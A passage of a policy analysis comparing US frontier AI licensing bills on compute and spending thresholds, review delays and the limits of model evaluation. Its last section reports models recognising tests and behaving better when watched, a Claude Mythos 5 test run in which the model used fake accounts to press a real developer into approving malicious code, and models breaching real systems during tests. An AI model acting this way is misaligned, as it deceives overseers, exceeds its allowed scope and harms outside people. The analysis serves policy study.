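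California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have the same problem. Both count compute from fine-tuning and later modifications along with the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). This stops a developer from splitting one huge run into several small ones to stay under the threshold. But it raises a question about a firm that adds $580 of training to a model already over 10^26 FLOP, because the firm's version is also over the threshold even though the firm supplied almost none of the compute.

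S. 5616 treats fine-tuners as developers, so the legal company could face the same evaluation as the large company. S. 2938 covers companies that "substantially modify" advanced systems, according to LegisLetter's summary. The FRONTIER Act also counts substantial modifications, but officials would have 180 days to set criteria for what is substantial, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If those criteria are sensible, most small adaptation jobs would fall outside the law.

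A drafter could solve the start-up's problem by counting only the compute that the modifying firm adds. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the legal job would fall below it by a factor of more than 2,000. But a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A better rule might exempt small modifications unless they weaken the safeguards that the original developer's permit required, though the firm would then have to run tests to show that its changes hadn't weakened them.

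Companies that only rent access to a model should not need their own permit, but RAAIA's text leaves some doubt about this too. It would make it a misdemeanour to use a frontier model without a permit. thezvi thought mere use deserved different treatment from improving a model. Deployment permits cover a specific set of users, so the developer's permit presumably covers a dentist whose booking software calls a licensed chatbot. The bill should have made this explicit, because if the developer's permit doesn't cover such users, a very large amount of ordinary software would need a permit.

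### What the fast track spares and what it lets through

RAAIA's two-page fast-track form is meant to reduce this burden. Its sample uses, such as fraud detection, navigation and weather forecasting, fairly describe the commercial AI that existed before chatbots, but they omit much of what small AI companies now sell, including coding assistants, customer-service agents, tutoring programs and tools for drafting contracts. The agency could add these products, since the list only gives examples. But they depend on a broadly capable model, and the case for the fast track is that a specialised system can do only a few things. Adding coding assistants would extend the short form to some of the most capable models in the world.

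The form therefore helps ordinary products less than its length suggests, and it can also let a capable model through. The extreme case is the economic forecaster that learns to model the whole world. Image generators are a more ordinary case. They are on the list, even though thezvi thought one could do frightening things with a prompt of 30 words or fewer. thezvi also asked how officials would know that a company used its system only as claimed, and whether a specialised purpose makes a system safe to train. If a model escapes or is stolen before the product exists, the product's stated use offers no protection.

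RAIA has a larger version of the same gap. It exempts narrow AI with limited applications, so a company with a $2 billion forecasting system might not have to fill in even a two-page form. SB 53's definition is slightly harder to get around. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a covered model must have broad training data, a design meant for general output, and the ability to adapt to a wide range of tasks. The first and third conditions concern the model itself, but the second depends partly on what the developer intended. S. 5616 handles this gap best, at least for the dangers it lists, because it covers large models built for fields such as biology even when they have no other use.

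A short form could work if it asked about access as well as purpose. Customers can't use a film recommender built on a frontier model to plan a cyberattack if they see only a list of titles, but they may be able to if they can type anything and read free text in reply. The form could ask which model the company started from, whether users can enter and receive free text, and who holds the weights. The answers would fit on two pages, and an inspector could check all three. The form wouldn't make the underlying model safe to train or store, so the fast track should cover only products built on a model that already has its own permits.

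### Whether a narrow bill stays narrow

Sacks predicts that cheaper computing will put most of Silicon Valley over any fixed compute threshold. He is right that more companies will cross it, but how soon depends on how high it is set. If the price of an operation halves every two years, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run would fall from $140 million to $35 million in four years and reach $1 million in about 14. A run at 10^25, the threshold Sacks attacked, would cost $14 million now and reach $1 million in under eight years. A run at RAAIA's threshold of 10^24 would already cost only about $1.4 million.

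As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, this was perhaps the most common criticism of the compute threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, and a later amendment added a requirement that the computing cost at least $100 million. With that floor, cheaper chips can't bring in smaller spenders. A dollar threshold has the opposite problem, because the same money buys a bigger training run each year. RAIA's $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 FLOP at the prices above. After prices halve twice, it would buy four times as much, and a developer could train a model larger than any of today's without a permit.

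Officials can also move a threshold, but the bills differ in which direction. RAAIA's agency would fix "inadequate" thresholds at its yearly review, and an agency that has to justify itself by preventing disasters will probably take "inadequate" to mean "too lenient". Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary from Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them. Start-ups outside that law would stay outside unless Congress changed it, but officials would also have to wait for Congress if a dangerous model appeared below the threshold.

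California had this argument in 2025 over SB 53. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust who counted as a covered developer. The legislature replaced that power with annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. It also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage. The Assembly committee's analysis attributes these changes to opponents' concerns. It still lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed, though some groups may not have had time to update their positions. One state bill is weak evidence, but political pressure narrowed this one's scope while the legislature was considering it. Sacks predicted what would happen after a law passes, and no American frontier AI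 law is old enough to test that.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^26 in about two years and 10^24 in a little over six. The cost would fall from $1.4 billion to $1.4 million over those six years, even if chips didn't get cheaper. By then, a fixed threshold could miss a dangerous model while still covering many harmless ones.

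This has already begun on a small scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini, which was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1's release. The Carnegie Endowment gives another example, DeepSeek's models, which fall below SB 53's threshold, and cites tests by CAISI as evidence that models below the threshold aren't necessarily free of risk.

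### Compute, spending or capability

The criteria for California's yearly review are useful for comparing thresholds. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes three relevant ones: how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

Compute does well on the first and used to do well on the second, but Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why it no longer does. When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used about 99% of the compute for a typical model. By 2025, observers put the share for later stages at 10% to 20% and expected it to grow. Developers also use models to generate training data. Suppose a lab spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on training and 3 × 10^25 on producing the data. With a threshold of 10^26, the law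 applies only if the compute used to produce the data counts, so the lab has a reason to prefer an accounting method that leaves it out. It's also unclear whether to count a failed run that the lab restarted, or training that continues after a model's release.

Outsiders would have trouble checking any of this. Jules Robins, the other reader of RAAIA, also worried that developers might train frontier models on scattered machines, which would be harder to notice than a single large cluster. thezvi expected such training to remain inefficient for some time but agreed that losing the ability to monitor compute would make every option worse.

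Spending is easier to check, because companies already keep accounts that auditors review. A developer also knows what it spent last year before it plans the next run. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company records it for tax or financial reporting. Because security and evaluation count, a lab near the threshold could cross it by spending more on safety. But the sums involved are small compared with $1 billion, and an exemption would tempt companies to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

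Any sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports concerns that developers will keep models slightly under 10^26 FLOP or structure their businesses to stay under $500 million in revenue. This incentive would be strongest under RAIA, because a developer would go from needing no permit to needing both a compulsory audit and a permit in one step. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, which makes each step smaller, and it counts affiliated companies together, so a large company couldn't avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up.

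Spending thresholds work least well against developers who copy expensive models. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model to reproduce the abilities of an expensive one. The Assembly's text of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. That would close part of the gap without covering the $1.4 million start-up, but distillation will probably get cheaper, which would let more copies fall below the threshold.

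The public cares about what a model can do. A capability threshold would cover dangerous models and exempt harmless ones, whatever they cost to train. But developers can't measure a model's capabilities before training it, and outsiders can't measure them without access to the model. A capability threshold does badly on all three of California's criteria, even if the tests are reliable.

Who a bill covers depends on how it combines thresholds as well as which ones it picks. The FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duties only to developers that meet all of its compute, revenue and spending tests, so each added test makes the group smaller. In *Vision into Action*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, instead proposed several thresholds, any one of which would bring a system under extra scrutiny. This approach would catch more of the dangerous models but would also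 subject more start-ups to that scrutiny.

LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, argues that different policies merit different criteria for inclusion, which suggests a way to reduce the conflict. A bill could use a low compute threshold for a one-page notice, a spending threshold for automatic permit duties, and a capability finding to cover individual models from smaller developers. RAAIA comes closest to this design, but it requires too much in its lowest tier and also defines that tier too loosely. The medium-concern tier excludes systems that belong in a higher tier, but the low-concern tier does not, so a dangerous model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would apparently count as low-concern until the agency changed the definition.

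The alternatives to licensing have the same gap. The FRONTIER Act's emergency stop applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP, so it couldn't stop a dangerous model below that size either. Cheap but dangerous models are a reason to choose thresholds carefully, whatever duties a bill imposes above them.

### Where the objection still applies

The verdicts below concern the direct burden on start-ups and ordinary software.

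| Text | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Unaffected | Licenses companies of any size whose models serve high-risk uses |
| RAAIA | Reduced for start-ups that train their own models; unaffected for many that adapt high-concern ones | Registration and tests begin at about $1.4 million, and a $580 modification may need a permit |
| RAIA | Answered | Exempts narrow AI and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training |
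| S. 5616 | Reduced | Training from scratch must cost about $140 million, but a firm that fine-tunes a covered model also counts as a developer |
| S. 2938 | Reduced | Same compute threshold, with an unclear rule on substantial modification |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | None yet | Thresholds not reported |
| FRONTIER Act, for comparison | Answered for start-ups that train their own models; reduced for those that adapt frontier models | No duties below 10^26 FLOP, and officials still have to define a substantial modification |

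Sacks's charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit RAIA well. A law that burdens only companies spending over $1 billion gives their smaller rivals an advantage, at least until those rivals grow. The charge fits RAAIA better, because a large company with a permits department could adapt its own models for 20 law firms much more easily than a ten-person company could.

Licensing under RAIA would still affect small companies as customers. A start-up that has designed its product around a model awaiting a permit has to wait too.

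## Does approval take too long?

How long a start-up waits for approval depends on the deadline in the statute, how often a change to the model requires a new application, and how many applications are ahead of it. A drafter has to deal with each of these separately, though objectors tend to treat delay as one problem.

### RAAIA's four clocks

With RAAIA's target of 60 days per application, a company that applied for its four permits one after another would wait 240 days.

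A sensible company would apply for permits while its other work continues. It needs a hardware permit only when its cluster changes, and it can apply for a training permit while its engineers are still finishing the previous model. Officials could consider the weights permit during the training run. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train that model. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 B200s would need a little over four months for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

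The deployment permit is harder to overlap with training, because it covers the final version of the model, which doesn't exist until training ends. With good planning, customers would wait about 60 days after the model is finished.

The weights permit has its own timing problem. Officials must consider how dangerous the weights are, but the company possesses the weights as soon as training produces them. The company therefore breaks the law by finishing its training run unless officials approve the permit beforehand, based on a forecast.

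RAIA requires only one permit, but the Center for AI Policy's announcement gives no deadline for the independent audit or for the government's review of it.

### How quickly models replace each other

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Model Lineage 2026* (2026). Fable 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 69 days after that, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

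OpenAI moved at a similar pace, releasing main models an average of about 65 days apart. partnerawesome's *AI Model Tracker* (2026) dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 18 November. Three other main models came out in between: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

A 60-day review lasts almost as long as the gap between a developer's flagship releases, so by the time the public got one model, the next would be nearly ready.

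Smaller releases are more frequent. Tech Jack Solutions counts seven Anthropic milestones between 24 November 2025 and 9 June 2026, or about one every 33 days. Rival companies also release models close together. In early 2026, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 appeared within 16 days.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 led a prominent ranking for about a week before Fable 5 overtook it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. A 60-day review is much longer than that lead, but if both models had gone through one, the lead would have started two months later and lasted just as long. Uneven reviews would do more damage. If officials had taken 60 days to review Opus 4.8 and 50 to review Fable 5, Opus 4.8 would probably have been out of date before it went on sale.

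This weakens Zuckerberg's argument about the cost of a month's delay, at least among companies that all need a licence. An equal wait postpones each model's revenue without shortening its commercial life. At a 10% cost of capital, tying up $1.4 billion of training costs for an extra 60 days costs about $23 million, which is under 2% of the cost of the run. However, rivals that don't need a licence gain the whole 60 days on companies that do.

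### What restarts the clock

On 10 February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its replies "more measured and grounded in tone". Few people would call that a new model. RAAIA requires a new deployment permit only after a substantial change, so this update would presumably not need one.

The clause on weights is stricter. As thezvi reads it, a permit to hold one set of weights covers only that exact set, so even slight retraining would require a new permit. thezvi's summary of the permit system refers to a "substantial model change", so the drafters may have meant to exempt small updates. If so, they should have included "substantial" in the weights clause too.

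The rule about users could also penalise companies that release models gradually. In April 2026 only selected companies had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). OpenAI likewise gave GPT-6 Astra to selected customers before releasing it broadly. Under RAAIA, each expansion of access could count as a substantial change to the user base. A company that launched to everybody at once would apply once, while one that expanded access in three steps might have to apply three times and wait a total of 180 days. Officials could avoid this by issuing one permit for all three steps that requires the company to pass a test before each.

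The EU's AI Act has a similar difficulty. Under *Recital 128*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment when its purpose changes or when a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" its compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that AI systems change frequently and that a modification can bring new duties or move a system into a different risk tier.

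### What happens when applications double

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If each lab released something every month, as Anthropic nearly did in the first half of 2026, and each release needed one permit, the agency would receive 60 applications a year. At 60 days per review, about ten would be open at any time (60 applications × 60 days / 365 days = 9.9).

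If applications double to 120 a year and the agency can still decide only 60, it will have a backlog of 60 after one year. A company that applies then will wait about a year before anyone opens its file. A year later, the wait will be about two years. The statute will still set a 60-day target, but companies won't be able to use it to predict when they will get a decision.

The number of applications could double without any new labs if officials treated one minor update to each model as substantial. If each release needed separate permits for training, weights and deployment, the original 60 applications would become 180.

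Long waits start well before applications exceed the review team's capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, applications arrive at random, vary a lot in difficulty, and go to one team that handles them one at a time. The average time from application to decision, in years, is then 1 / (capacity − arrivals), with both measured per year. A team that can decide 66 applications and receives 60 takes a sixth of a year on average, or 61 days. If it receives 63, which is 5 per cent more, the average doubles to a third of a year, or 122 days.

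A real agency would have several teams, which changes the figures but not the pattern. To keep waits short, it needs spare staff who will sometimes have little to do, and legislatures don't like paying for them.

AI could help reviewers, but it may help applicants more. The Department of Energy reports that an AI tool produced a 208-page nuclear licensing document in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* reports that one federal agency expects AI to shorten its environmental assessments by three to 60 days. If applications come to take almost no effort to write, companies will probably submit more and longer ones.

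### Staff and money

Suppose, for illustration, that each application occupies eight specialists for 60 days. Ten open applications would then need 80 specialists. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, the total is $40 million a year. Romney's S. 5616 allows 50 special hires, enough for six teams of eight, which could decide about 36 applications a year. If 60 applications arrived each year, the backlog would grow by about 24 a year.

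Congress has considered larger sums. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, along with fees and higher pay for technical experts, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. At this level of funding, Khan expects the main shortages to be in expert staff and classified computing facilities. Ordinary computing matters less because testing a model takes far less of it than training one.

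The FRONTIER Act dropped these provisions. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July text authorises no appropriations, gives the new office no special hiring authority and allows it very few fees. Such an office would probably license auditors late, and developers would keep releasing models in the meantime. A licensing agency with the same constraints would delay the releases themselves. Under licensing, underfunding the regulator therefore hurts developers, which gives them a reason to lobby for a well-staffed one.

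Developers could also pay the $40 million themselves. Over 60 applications, that is about $670,000 each, or 0.05% of the cost of a $1.4 billion training run. Developers would gladly pay that to avoid a second 60-day wait. But the agency would then depend on fees from about five companies whose applications it might have to refuse.

### What drug approval suggests

Application fees can shorten reviews by paying for more reviewers. In the early 1990s, the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. Congress let it charge drug companies fees starting in 1992, and the agency hired more reviewers. Over the next decade, typical approval times for standard drugs fell by roughly half. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million.

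The FDA's published goal is to decide 90% of applications for novel drugs within 10 months of accepting them for review, or within six months for priority drugs. Acceptance can take another 60 days, the same time RAAIA allows for an entire review. Even a priority drug can therefore take eight months, about as long as RAAIA's four permits would take in sequence. The FDA's workload is not enormous, since it approves around 50 novel drugs a year.

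The comparison with drug approval is weak for three reasons. A successful drug can sell under patent for a decade, so its maker can tolerate an eight-month review much more easily than a lab whose flagship model is out of date in ten weeks. The drug also stays the same molecule after approval, while a model may change every month. And drug companies spend years on clinical trials before they apply, so the FDA mostly judges existing results, whereas AI evaluators would have to do much of the testing themselves within the 60 days.

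Drug approval is good evidence that more funding shortens queues, but much weaker evidence that a new agency could examine a frontier model thoroughly in two months.

### When the deadline passes

OpenAI's June blueprint includes a deadline rule. The licensing version of that rule is approval by default, which would let a developer release its model if the agency missed the deadline. Khan objects that such a rule constrains developers least when the agency is most overloaded.

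If 120 applications arrive and the agency can decide only 60, half the models will be released without a finished review. These would probably be the models that most need one, because difficult cases take longest. A developer with something to hide could make an unfinished review more likely by submitting several applications in the same week.

Refusal by default ensures that no model is released unreviewed, but it also keeps safe models off the market because officials are busy. Refused companies then apply again, which makes the queue longer. Under RAAIA, training a model after a refusal is a felony, so if silence counted as refusal, a staff shortage could expose a company to much heavier penalties. However, a formal refusal gives the company something to appeal, which a pending application may not.

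Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic approval. This would help with an occasional difficult case, but not if an agency receives twice as many applications as it can handle, because it would still have undecided applications when the extensions ended.

A better rule would depend on whether the developer can undo the release. Approval by default is tolerable for a small update to a licensed model on the developer's own servers, since the developer can restore the old version if officials find a problem later. Developers should not release a new flagship, or weights that anyone can download, until officials explicitly approve the release. Flagships would still face delays, but an unreviewed one could do a great deal of harm before anyone restored the old version.

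### Shortening the wait without skipping the review

Under a conditional permit, officials might allow access for 50 vetted companies after two weeks and finish the review while those companies use the model. Developers already release some models this way, and it would bring in revenue early. However, one of the 50 could misuse the model or lose control of an account. Officials may also find it harder to refuse full release once large customers rely on the product.

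Review during training would save more time. If officials examined intermediate versions over the four months of a run, they might need only 15 days with the finished model. RAAIA's training permit already calls for a plan of what the government will learn as training proceeds, so reviewing intermediate versions would be a natural addition. But late stages of training can add abilities that earlier versions lacked, and a reviewer who has already spent three months on a model may not look hard for them. Giving outsiders access to unfinished models also creates more chances for theft.

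An AI agency could also reduce delays from the hardware permit by letting a company put up the building while it waits for permission to install the chips. This would add very little risk, because an empty data centre can't train anything. The Environmental Protection Agency now similarly lets companies begin some construction before they have an air-pollution permit, as long as they don't start on the equipment that emits pollution, according to E&E News' *EPA revamps air permitting to boost artificial intelligence*.

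For updates, the most useful remedy is to clear whole classes of change in advance. The FDA does this for changes in how companies make approved drugs. Major changes need approval first, some moderate ones can go ahead after 30 days if the agency doesn't object, and minor ones go in an annual report. Some air-pollution rules are quicker still. In Lincoln, Nebraska, a company can make an administrative change as soon as it requests it, and the city then has 60 days to rule on the request. The American Samoa Bar Association's *Permit modification procedures* sets out a similar rule for minor modifications.

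A developer could change an AI model's tone as soon as it notified the regulator. An update that modestly raised the model's test scores could take effect if the regulator didn't object within ten days. A new base model or a weaker safeguard would need a full review. Industry might accept this, since OpenAI asks in its blueprint for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation.

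Small changes can add up. If each update may raise a score by 4%, ten updates could raise it by 48% without any official reviewing the result. The agency should therefore compare each update with the last version it fully reviewed. It would also have to decide what counts as minor. For example, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. That increase could matter for safety, because an attacker with a faster model can search for more software flaws before anyone fixes them.

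### Why narrow scope doesn't help the flagship

RAIA's exemptions would keep most AI companies out of its queue. If a bill also cleared minor updates in advance, five labs that each released a flagship every 65 days would submit about 28 applications a year, with four or five open at a time. On the assumptions above, about 40 specialists could handle them, fewer than the 50 special hires in Romney's bill.

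Each of those applications, however, would be for a company's best model, the one whose delay costs the most. A narrower law exempts the models that are easier to review, so the average review may take longer even though the queue is shorter. A small office would also find it harder to handle several applications at once. If three labs applied within 16 days, as the early 2026 releases suggest they might, an office with four reviews already open could be short of staff for months.

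Narrow scope therefore weakens the objection about queues but doesn't shorten the flagship's 60-day wait. A rule that cleared minor updates in advance would address most of the complaint about repeat applications, but RAAIA doesn't have one.

The alternatives would cause less delay, since neither the FRONTIER Act nor S. 5616 makes every release wait for a decision. Current federal practice is harder to rank, because the wait for GPT-5.6 was only 12 days, but the export controls on Fable and Mythos had no deadline.

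Delay is therefore a fair reason to prefer a blocking power to a licence, which takes about two months longer for a flagship model. The extra wait is justified if reviewers' tests can identify the dangerous models in that time, but not otherwise.

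## Do regulators know what to test for?

Critics of licensing doubt that reviewers could tell dangerous models from safe ones, however long they had. A licence needs a pass mark, a result that entitles the developer to permission. The pass mark is valid only if models that meet it are less likely to cause a catastrophe than models that don't. Officials can pick a number, but critics argue that the science of AI evaluation isn't yet good enough to identify a valid one.

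### Showing that a model can, and that it can't

If a model breaks into a well-defended test network even once, testers know it can do so. They learn much less from a failure. The model may have been unlucky or performed below its real ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions.

A test in which a model does something dangerous is enough for an official to block it, but an official who approves a model has to believe that it can't do the dangerous thing or that its safeguards will hold when somebody tries to get around them. Under RAIA, auditors would make the second kind of judgment, certifying that a model's safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

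Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran preliminary tests and wrote that it could not rule out that level. This was an honest answer, but it would give an official little help in deciding on a permit application, because a developer with poor enough tests could write the same sentence about a model nowhere near the threshold.

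### A test that gave a clear answer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later got a much firmer result. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had worked out how attackers might get in and put the design through a security review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that nobody had planted a way in.

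Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the test network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI also tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a control. It failed every time, which suggests that the network was not simply easy.

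However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and it notes that the results don't describe the public versions. Its blog post adds that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A licensing panel would therefore have learned that, without safeguards, the model could do a lot of damage for someone who stole its weights, which is a good reason to demand strong protection against theft. The panel still wouldn't know whether OpenAI's safeguards stop ordinary customers from doing the same damage, and finding out raises the original problem of showing what customers can't do.

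Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty about a model's success rate. A model that fails all 12 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, so 300 runs would cost roughly $50,000, which any frontier lab can afford. But more runs don't help if the testers gave the model the wrong tools, or if it behaves differently outside the test.

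### What METR could and couldn't confirm

Hacking is relatively easy to test for because a simulated network behaves much like a real one. Misalignment, where a model pursues something its developer didn't intend, is much harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the resulting risk of catastrophe is low. Some of the argument's eight main claims concern things nobody has observed. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, based partly on Anthropic's experience with its earlier models, is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely.

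METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

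An agency could perhaps have licensed those models based on that review, but the reason, that they were not capable enough, wouldn't carry over to the next ones. Models will become capable enough at some point, and a frontier licensing agency would spend most of its time on models more capable than any it had seen before.

For their light October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Even with this access, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about the answer.

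Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. A licensing agency could see such evidence but would have to keep it secret, so neither the public nor the applicant's rivals could check whether the agency's decision made sense.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If that threshold had been the legal boundary between two tiers, Anthropic's duties for those models would have depended on whether officials accepted its assessment or METR's.

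Reviewers can at least reject a bad argument, even when they can't certify that an argument is sound. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and METR expected the company to revise the text. A licensing agency could usefully require developers to support their conclusions in the same way, but it still wouldn't know that their models are safe.

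### When a model recognises the test

Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by miclchen in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test may be dangerous in real use, so its test results could mislead officials.

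In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). If every run was equally likely to go wrong, a tester who stopped after five would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

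Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The scores could reflect better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A licensing panel should count the scores in the applicant's favour if training explains them. But if the models behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, the panel has learned very little about how the model will behave after release, and a higher pass mark wouldn't help.

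Officials couldn't fix this by marking every score down, because a score can also be too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that treats its targets as simulated may behave worse in a test than it would at work.

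### What this means for RAAIA's 80% trigger

A dangerous model could stay below the 80% benchmark score that moves a medium-concern system into RAAIA's permit tier. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to solve it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. That is a score of 30% if the benchmark counts finished attacks and 69% if it counts steps, both too low to trigger the rule. Yet an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time.

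RAAIA's general definition of a high-concern system would probably still cover such a model, since one dangerous capability is enough. But officials would then be relying on their own judgement rather than on the 80% rule.

The trigger also works only if scores rise slowly enough for a monthly test to catch the increase. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. These are separate models, not stages of one training run, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a benchmark that goes from 0% to 100% between consecutive main releases may also give little warning during training.

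Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Mythos Preview solved the older range in April, and AISI's hardest one had been solved by the start of December. RAAIA's agency would have to update its criteria only once a year. It could do so more often, but each new benchmark needs its own evidence that 80% is the right threshold.

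RAAIA's penalty for sabotaging a score wouldn't help if a model scores badly because it has recognised the test, since the developer hasn't sabotaged anything and may not know that the model recognised it.

### Where each bill gets its standard

The bills differ in who writes the pass mark and in who benefits when the evidence is unclear.

| Text | Source of the standard | What somebody must show | If the evidence is ambiguous |
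|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | Rubrics that the agency writes and scores | The developer's application scores high enough | Panel can refuse, attach conditions or ask for revisions |
| RAIA | Private auditors, then the agency | Safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe | No permit unless the auditors certify the safeguards |
| S. 5616 | Evaluation and rubric from the review office | The model adds an insufficiently mitigated risk | No prohibition |
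| S. 2938 | Energy Department tests, with no pass mark | The developer took part | Release can go ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Federal standards, with government evaluators inside companies | The model meets the standards | Depends on how officials write the standards |
| FRONTIER Act, for comparison | The bill's own definition, which private auditors apply | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Release can go ahead unless the Secretary issues an emergency order |

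RAAIA lets an agency set the requirements and revise them as it learns. As thezvi explains, this was a response to the complaint that nobody yet knows the right requirements and that a statute is hard to change. thezvi valued the flexibility but feared that the requirements would ratchet up, come under industry's influence or turn into nonsense. Jules Robins, who liked the bill much more than most readers did, thought that much of it would need a lot more research and rule-making to become effective. An agency is better placed than Congress to work out what to require, but it would still have to develop the missing science.

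Private auditors would have the same difficulty. They may be more skilled than a new agency's staff and quicker to adopt new tests, but METR is experienced, and its reviews show how little an evaluator can establish even with good access. An auditor under RAIA would have to be more confident than METR was or refuse the certificate.

The SAFE draft proposes evaluators who work inside a company, where they could watch the model do ordinary work for staff, with no test for it to recognise. They would therefore be more useful for judging how a model behaves than a panel that sees it for 60 days. But this access wouldn't establish what score should count as safe, and Congress would be leaving that decision to whoever writes the federal standards.

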